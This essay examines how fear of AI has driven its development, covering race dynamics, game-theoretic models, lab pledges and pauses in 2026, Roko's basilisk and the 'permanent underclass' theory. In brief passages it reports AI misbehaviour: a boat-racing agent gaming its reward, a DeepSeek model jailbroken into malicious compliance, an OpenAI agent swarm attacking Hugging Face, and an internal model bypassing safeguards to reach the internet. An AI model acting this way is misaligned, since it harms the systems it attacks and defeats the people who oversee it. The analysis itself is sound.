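The most influential version of this argument today is that China might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *2028* argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on their power. It also argues that AI will affect the military balance. Anthropic therefore thinks the outcome depends partly on where developers build the most capable systems first. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic had told the US Senate in December 2025 that current decisions would determine whether that would be in democracies or in authoritarian states.

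Much of this fear is about concentrated power, in the hands of a government whose AI obeys it. Anthropic also connects China to accidents and misuse, saying that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the premise that the others are less careful, at least about misuse, but they offer little evidence about which country's AI is more likely to escape control.

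Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. It warns that if the two countries are nearly level, companies will feel pressure to skip safety work and governments will hesitate to regulate. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, its developers might spend six months of that time making their systems safe, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile".

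The plan needs a large lead, and in May 2026 Anthropic could only say that American systems were at least several months ahead. With a lead of eight months, a six-month delay would leave two. This makes it easy for opponents to use the argument against the people who make it. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei replied in November that the United States can slow down while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that fear of China is therefore a weaker objection to a pause.

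Anthropic's own evidence also casts doubt on how far China would get alone. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close partly through loopholes in the export controls and partly through large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, Chinese labs' progress depends partly on American labs' progress, and they would probably slow down to some extent if the American labs did. In the worked example, part of China's progress therefore belongs in d.

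Other critics doubt that China is the right thing to fear. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. Anthropic would cite Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments and exports of surveillance technology. But Anthropic is not impartial, because it competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from restrictions on them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, governing it within one group of countries cannot be enough. An AI takeover would cross borders wherever it began.

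The China argument is therefore weaker than it looks for someone who mainly fears takeover. It is stronger for someone who mainly fears permanent dictatorship, because that person can reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of losing control of AI in exchange for a lower risk that the Chinese Communist Party controls it.

### Clark's "appropriate fear"

People who both fear AI and build it don't always argue "better us than them". In a speech at a Berkeley conference, later published in *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) said he was "deeply afraid". He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who turn on the light today find "true creatures", meaning powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

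Clark's fear has specific causes. In 2016 he and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The boat repeatedly drove in circles, crashed into walls and set itself on fire instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. Clark sees the same problem in modern language models, which learn to satisfy an imperfect measure of helpfulness. Anthropic's latest model at the time also showed more signs of being aware that it was a tool. And AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors, so he could not rule out that a future system would want a say in its own design.

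Clark calls himself an optimist about both the speed of the technology and people's ability to align it, though he thinks success is uncertain. In the speech, this optimism explains why he keeps building better than fear does. He expects rapid progress "as long as we give it the resources it needs to grow in capability", so progress depends on a choice that he and his colleagues are making. He does not say that someone worse would build these systems if Anthropic stopped.

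His fear leads him to ask AI developers to tell the public what worries them and to spend more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and other people outside the field. He also asks the public to make demands of companies like his. He says that people who are anxious about misaligned AI systems should "force us to publish details on this".

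## What happens when several developers reason this way?

When two developers both accept the "better us than them" argument, each becomes the rival the other fears. Suppose the managers of one lab doubt a competitor's caution. They buy more chips and bring their next training run forward so they will have time for safety work once they are ahead. The competitor's managers notice the chips and the new schedule but can't see the good intentions, and they have their own doubts about the first lab. They hurry too, which gives the first lab more reason to worry than it had at the start.

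Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. In the standard example, two countries each build up an army purely for defence and frighten each other into an arms race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), frontier-lab employees wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". With AI, a lab that skips precautions to stay ahead could also lose control of its own system.

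### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how dangerous such a race could become. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

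A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI succeeds with probability s either way and the team values its own success more by e. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins,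 so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

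Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

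The risk rises with the enmity between teams and, in most situations, with their number. It falls as µ rises, because a team gains little from skimping on safety when skill largely determines who wins.

More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team could overtake by cutting its own to just below s − Δ. This isn't worth the danger if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), the value to the second team of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 takes only 20% of the possible precautions. Public information is most dangerous when the teams are nearly level, because the leader must cut its precautions to stay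 ahead.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency.

### How fear acts as enmity

Some of the fears that motivated the AI labs are enmity in this sense. When Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", they were worried about what a rival would do with AI that worked. In the model, someone who thinks a rival's success would mean permanent dictatorship has an enmity close to 1 and will accept a large risk of disaster to win.

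Fear of a careless rival has the same effect as enmity, although e doesn't capture it, since e measures only how much a team dislikes a rival's success. If two teams have no enmity and µ is 1, both should choose complete safety. But suppose each mistakenly believes that the other will choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that chooses 0.5 + d then expects to win with probability (1 − d)²/2, so its expected payoff is 0.5 + d(1 − d)²/2. This is highest when d is one third, which means a safety level of about 0.83. Each team gives up some safety to make a careless winner less likely, so their fear raises the real risk from zero to about 17%.

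If the teams could inspect each other's precautions, they would discover the mistake, and both would return to complete safety. This is a good argument for letting outsiders into the labs, even for someone who trusts the staff. However, inspection helps only when the suspicion is wrong, because a team that finds out its rival is careless has more reason to hurry.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured the enmity between real labs, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and suggest refining it with uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, or a race that unfolds over time. The teams in the model cannot negotiate or obey a law. They can also achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, which would be impossible if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

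The model also assumes that precautions only put a developer at a disadvantage. In practice, a method that makes an AI system easier to control may make it a better product, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt it. It may also bring in customers and money that speed up the race.

Armstrong and colleagues do capture one important feature of an AI takeover by setting every team's payoff from a disaster at zero. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, this implies that a disaster hurts all teams equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. That assumption would fit a faulty product that ruins its maker better than an AI system that escapes from one lab and endangers everybody.

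*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would probably leave less time for alignment and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. The race would also encourage secrecy, so the public would have less chance to debate the risks.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that gives some reason for hope. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fear of the technology can therefore slow the race, even though fear of a rival would speed it up.

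Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the older model's finding that ignorance is safer. The results probably differ because the teams in that model choose their safety level without any way to reward restraint. A firm that will slow down only while its rival does needs to see what the rival is doing.

### Did worried people speed AI up?

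In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The claim about DeepMind has good support, since Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel when few investors took AGI seriously. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. When Altman first emailed Musk about a new lab, the reason he gave was to get ahead of Google. But Altman knew better than most people what had influenced him, and Yudkowsky had spent years spreading the idea that superintelligence mattered.

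Still, "more than anyone else" is hard to believe. Google researchers with no particular concern about alignment invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Yudkowsky had also become one of the industry's harshest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed crediting him with helping to build it.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano's work is a better test, because he was trying to make AI safer and the work contributed to a very successful product. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and at first considered testing the idea with artificial feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving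 later started a team that applied RLHF to language models.

Christiano thought people would need help from AI to supervise systems whose work they could not easily judge, and he saw RLHF as a first step towards that kind of supervision. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. According to one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

That month, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the decision to develop RLHF. He argued that researchers learn little about harder alignment problems until they have built and tested the basic solution. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, and that simpler methods worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. In his view, if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

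In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not in the top ten. He thought he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

In the comments, a critic had already disputed the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and made it easy to use, and that the public had not realised how good language models had become. He expected a version trained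 on examples of good dialogue instead to have had a very similar effect.

Another reply compared the $10 billion with the critic's own estimate of total AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion. The extra money would be 2% to 5% of that total, which might bring AGI forward by a week or two. The same reply included a guess that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic answered that much of the extra money would go directly into attempts to build AGI, and so would do several times as much harm as ordinary AI investment. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

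Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided some evidence a few weeks later. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it with the best alternative to RLHF, and he considered the result commercially unviable. If he was right on both counts, RLHF had mattered a great deal to ChatGPT's success. But his account of Sydney's training relied on an outsider's guess. Comparisons between two of OpenAI's earlier models, one trained with RLHF and one without, are not conclusive either, because the models may have differed in other ways.

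Another commenter objected that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done little good for safety as well as little harm. Christiano answered that it matters when and how people do things, even if somebody would have done them eventually. This is reasonable, but it means he has to accept responsibility for some acceleration if he wants credit for the safety benefits. His case is strongest if his work accelerated AI development by a few days but advanced alignment by much more than that.

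### Anthropic's effect on its rivals

Founding a new lab may speed up the race more than any single technique. Amodei has conceded that a leading company accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

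Dividing the same people and money among more labs can change what they do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Anthropic's arrival also brought new investment into the industry, so the pool probably grew. Both points count against a possible defence of Anthropic, that its founders would have worked on AI anyway and that OpenAI might have moved faster if they had stayed.

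Nobody can know how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because worried people worked on it, since we can't rerun the past 15 years without them. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google might have released a chatbot soon afterward or waited for years. DeepMind might have failed without Thiel's money, or it might soon have found another investor.

A faster race might also have had some benefits. ChatGPT attracted investors, but it also alarmed the public and politicians, and the heads of the labs signed the *Statement on AI Risk* only six months after ChatGPT's release. People who worry about AI clearly helped speed up its development by introducing founders to investors, developing a method behind ChatGPT and starting new competitors. It is much less clear whether the time lost mattered more than what they learned.

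### Promises to stop

Two of the labs promised to stop in certain circumstances. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to AGI first. OpenAI said it would settle the details in agreements made at the time, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

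By the reasoning of *Racing to the Precipice*, this is an excellent promise, because it would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them when the stakes were highest. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend joint projects and mergers. But the promise is easiest to keep when one lab is clearly ahead, and their model predicts the most danger when the leaders are nearly level. In a close race, OpenAI can reasonably believe that it will finish first, in which case it has no obligation to help anyone. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the condition.

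Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause its own development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change follows from the "better us than them" argument. If a careful lab stops while a careless one is level with it, the careless one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, because a leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer. But if every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, none of them would have to stop in a close race. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to accept a loss for the sake of safety, while the new one lets it continue by citing its competitors.

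### The September appeal

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, seven months after Anthropic weakened its pledge. Two developments had convinced him that the labs needed to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

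The outside evaluators he proposed would check what a company was really doing, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, though some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed right away only to the evaluators and did not promise to slow down alone.

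The proposal addresses the security dilemma fairly directly. Inspection would help labs correct mistaken fears about each other, and common limits would let a lab be careful without falling behind. Amodei wanted progress slow enough for safety work to keep up, but he did not ask anyone to stop.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This counts against the idea that competition prevents their leaders from even discussing restraint. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But competition, profit and opposition from Trump stood in the way of a coordinated effort. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued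 its safety work.

On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Such promises may build trust, but a lab that suspects its rivals of breaking them still has a reason to hurry.

### The pauses

That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, and it later called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems are not at a disadvantage.

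An AI developer can therefore stop expensive work before a law or an agreement forces it to. But OpenAI had just learned that its safeguards did not work, which gave it a reason to stop even if its leaders had never worried about human extinction. A company might also stop work after an ordinary security breach. The pause is better evidence that an incident can interrupt the race than that a general fear of takeover can interrupt it.

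Anthropic's November delay is more informative because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said Anthropic did this "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

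Anthropic also made changes during the delay that it could not have made by issuing a statement. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

These measures had limits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Amodei recommended that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and exempted safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented all the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

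The gap between 14 days and 60 fits a security dilemma. Amodei thinks the longer wait would be right for everyone, but Anthropic alone would be at a disadvantage if it went first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, quotes him as calling even the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

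It is hard to tell how much the delay has hurt Anthropic so far. Its shares, first sold to the public 11 days earlier, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved the price.

### Did the rivals slow down too?

The other labs supported restraint again on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. But they wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

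Google may not have slowed down. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained some of them before Amodei's appeal, so the releases alone do not show that it took advantage of its rivals' caution. But they suggest that a pause at one or two labs need not slow the rest of the industry.

Axios found that by the end of November, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, the appeal had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei now wanted Congress to give the government power to block the training or release of dangerous models. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Unlike a single company's pledge, a law could assure a lab that if it waited, its American competitors would have to wait too, though it would not bind Chinese labs.

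David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses that produce many small, customised models cannot. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies, but a new frontier lab would still face costs that Anthropic can easily afford. For someone worried about takeover, this may even be an advantage, since fewer competitors usually mean less danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power has good reason to side with Sacks.

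## Do some people support AI out of fear for themselves?

Founders who argue "better us than them" claim to be acting for everyone. Other people may support AI to protect themselves. They might hope that a future AI will spare those who helped it, want to merge with AI so that it can't leave them behind, or want to get rich before machines do most paid work. Fear of punishment by a future AI is the most famous of these motives, but there is hardly any evidence that it has led anyone to fund or build AI. There is much better evidence that people take jobs in AI because they fear being poor.

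### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that a powerful future AI might torture people who had known about it but had not done enough to help create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely reading it would supposedly put you in danger.

Strangely, the threat in this argument is supposed to influence people before the AI exists. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* traces this idea to a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Two players must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under causal decision theory,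 which judges a choice only by what it causes.

But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice. You will each get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you don't, so it is better to cooperate. Yudkowsky proposed a "timeless decision theory" that accounts for such correlations, even between agents who live centuries apart.

Roko applied this reasoning to threats. Suppose Alice is alive today and knows the complete program of Bob, an AI that people will build later. If she can see that Bob will reward her for leaving him money and hurt her otherwise, she has a reason to pay now. With a superintelligence in Bob's place, the argument goes roughly as follows:

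1. People eventually build a benevolent superintelligence.
2. It could have saved many lives by arriving sooner, so it wants people in the past to have hurried.
3. It therefore commits itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risk but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it.
4. Some people foresee this and give more, so the AI arrives sooner.

*Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki hostile to LessWrong, says the AI could punish long-dead people by simulating them. This is frightening only if you believe that a simulation of you would be you. People who had never thought about such an AI would be safe, because the threat could not have influenced them.

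Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky then had in mind, because it might torture the people who had tried to help. That AI would pursue what humans would want if they had thought things through. People often retell the story backwards, as if Roko had told others to obey the AI.

Roko also suggested that people could satisfy the AI cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, a version of the buyer in another branch of the universe would win and donate the money. When someone asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

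### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, torturing people uses resources and cannot change what they did. The AI therefore has no reason to carry out its threat under causal decision theory, which is the most popular theory among working decision theorists, according to LessWrong. An AI that followed a theory like Yudkowsky's might reason differently, but it would still do best if people believed the threat and it never had to act on it. Alice can rule out a bluff only because she knows Bob's program. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose.

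People can also refuse to give in. If the AI can predict that threats won't change your behaviour, it gains nothing by threatening you. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a simpler game, in which two people share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. If one player thinks $5 each is fair but the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so she would do better by offering an even split. Nobody has proved whether a theory like Yudkowsky's can resist every kind of blackmail.

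Many opposite threats are also possible. For example, a future AI might punish you for helping to create it, perhaps because it resents its own existence. Helping makes you safer only if you are more likely to be punished for not helping than to be punished equally for helping, and nobody knows enough about the motives of future AIs to say which is more likely. If the punishment is terrible enough, even a tiny difference in likelihood might seem important, but you still wouldn't know whether helping made you safer.

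Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because an eternity in heaven or hell outweighs anything you might give up on earth. Pascal considered only one possible god, and another might punish people who believe out of self-interest. According to RationalWiki, Roko conceded in 2020 that this objection also refutes the basilisk argument.

The anthropologist Beth Singler, then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, took an interest in the basilisk's resemblance to Pascal's wager. In *Don't Read This Post*, so titled because readers would learn about the basilisk from it, Singler (2016) announced a conference paper on the subject, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The paper treats thought experiments about the Singularity as implicit religion, meaning beliefs that work like a religion for people who consider themselves secular.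 "This narrative is an example of implicit religion," she says in The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*.

The comparison with hell helps explain why the basilisk could frighten people who would dismiss a preacher's threats. Like hell, the basilisk involves an all-powerful judge who punishes the dead, and it is hardest on those who heard the message and did too little. But the resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong, and people could fear the basilisk without supporting AI, just as people can fear hell without doing what the preacher asks.

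### Did anyone act on it?

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic from the forum for about five years. He wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea. Roko later wished he had never come across the ideas behind it.

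Most of LessWrong's users had rejected the argument, but the ban led outsiders to assume they believed it. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but feared that someone might find a version that worked. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since he thought reading about the argument could do nobody any good. The moderators also deleted refutations that might have calmed frightened readers, some of whom wrote to RationalWiki for help.

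In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, 21% of the roughly 1,600 people who answered had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of these said it was only because they worry about everything. About 6% had once worried about it for a day or more, and 13 people for a month or longer. Only 75 people, about 5%, thought Roko's argument was correct. The respondents chose to take part, so the true shares may be different, but a few people evidently suffered a good deal.

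The same survey has the closest thing to evidence that the basilisk raised money. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to Yudkowsky's institute. But they gave only $6,601 in total, about 5% of all reported donations, which is roughly in line with their 5% share of respondents. People who had merely felt anxious about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated. People who worry about the basilisk probably also worry about AI in general, which would be reason enough to donate.

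A few people with ties to the field have taken the idea seriously. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, wrote that people were foolish not to. But the clearest case of an engineer who builds AI to avoid punishment is a fictional one, the programmer Gilfoyle in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, who works on an AI project because he expects "our digital overlords" to punish those who didn't help. The basilisk also brought Musk and the musician Grimes together, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. But the reasons Musk gave for starting OpenAI were about Google and the danger to humanity, not his own punishment.

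Among real engineers, Anthony Levandowski comes closest to supporting AI out of fear for himself. He co-founded Google's self-driving car programme in 2009, and in 2015 he registered a church, Way of the Future, to promote the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. In The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, the anthropologist Webb Keane says Levandowski has hinted that following his lead could determine whether people become pets or livestock once machines are in charge.

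It is hard to tell whether Levandowski believed this, and Keane thinks outsiders can only speculate. The church had no money or activities in its first two years. He drafted its bylaws in May 2017, the day after Uber, then his employer, threatened to fire him for not cooperating in a lawsuit over files he had taken from Google. Even if he was sincere, he had worked on autonomous machines for years before founding the church, so fear of an AI god is unlikely to have been his original motive.

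Many people may have a milder version of the same thought. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which about 12% said they were polite to AI in case of a robot uprising. Some were presumably joking, and saying "please" to a chatbot takes almost no effort.

### Merging with AI

Some people who expect AI to surpass humans would rather become part of it than be ruled by it. Musk gives this as a reason for Neuralink, the company he co-founded in 2016 to develop brain implants. In a 2019 presentation of its work, he said that even benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection between brain and computer would give them the option of merging with AI. He thinks slow communication with machines, for example by typing with their thumbs, holds people back.

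Altman made a similar case in "The Merge", a December 2017 blog post. He expected conflict if humans and AI both wanted to be the dominant species, and thought a merger was probably the best outcome for humanity. Otherwise, he thought, people might create digital intelligence and then fade away. He defined merging broadly, to include anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and thought it had already begun with smartphones and social media.

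Both men have since acted on the idea. Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient in January 2024, and in January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman had co-founded. But brain implants can be worth developing even if superintelligence never arrives. Neuralink's first patients had paralysis and used their implants to control computers. Musk and Altman also speak of humanity's future and not just their own, so their motive may be less selfish than it sounds.

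The wish to merge with AI is a weak reason to build it quickly. If people need implants to keep up with superintelligence, they have reason to delay it until the implants are ready. The wish probably supports AI development indirectly, by making a future full of superhuman machines seem bearable to people who would otherwise oppose it.

Merging with AI is also unlikely to prevent a takeover. An AI system that thinks thousands of times faster than a person may gain nothing from merging with one. If its aims conflict with ours, a direct connection to people's brains could make it more dangerous. Developers would still have to solve alignment before anyone could safely merge with an AI system.

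### The "permanent underclass"

A more down-to-earth fear has spread among AI workers in San Francisco. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, by the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), describes a popular theory that people have only a few years to build wealth before AI and robots can do every job and everyone is stuck in their class. The machines' owners would live off them, and the rest would depend on welfare with no way to work their way up. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, summed up his peers' view by calling this year the "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

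Fear of the underclass differs from fear of an AI takeover because it concerns a future in which owners still control their machines. In a takeover, the owners' shares would be worth nothing. Fear of the underclass is therefore a reason to get a well-paid job at an AI company, but someone who also fears a takeover, as many people do, has a reason to worry about what the company is building.

Fear of losing one's livelihood to AI can outweigh fear of a takeover. A hypothetical engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will leave most people without paid work, and a few years at a frontier lab would earn her enough to live on if it does. She also believes that her work there would raise the chance of a takeover by one in a million. For her own sake, she should probably take the job, because a 20% chance of needing the money matters far more to her than such a small increase in the risk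 of a takeover.

But that danger falls on everyone. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, raising the chance of one by one in a million adds 8,000 expected deaths. If 10,000 engineers make the same choice, together they raise the chance by about one percentage point. These engineers need only believe that AI will arrive whether or not they personally help, whereas the founders in earlier sections needed to believe that their lab was more careful than its rivals.

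Some AI workers do seem to reason like this. Sun reports that tech workers are scrambling for lucrative AI jobs to secure their finances, even when they have ethical doubts. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people "feel like there are not that many opportunities to make money in the future", referring to those who may find it distasteful to profit from a technology that its makers say could kill everyone. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun in June 2026, also lists the wish to escape a permanent underclass among lab researchers' motives.

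This is better evidence than any about the basilisk, but it comes from conversations with people Sun knows or met, and nobody has counted how many AI workers feel this way. Fear of poverty is also hard to separate from the ordinary wish to be rich. Some young researchers in San Francisco earn millions of dollars, and that salary would attract many people who had never heard of the underclass theory. A few may say they are escaping poverty because they are uncomfortable admitting that they want the money.

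The theory may well be wrong. According to Sun, most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. David Autor, an economist at MIT, argues that new industries will emerge because people keep finding new things to want. But Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works with Anthropic's research institute, is among those who think no job is safe in the long run if AI can outperform people at everything.

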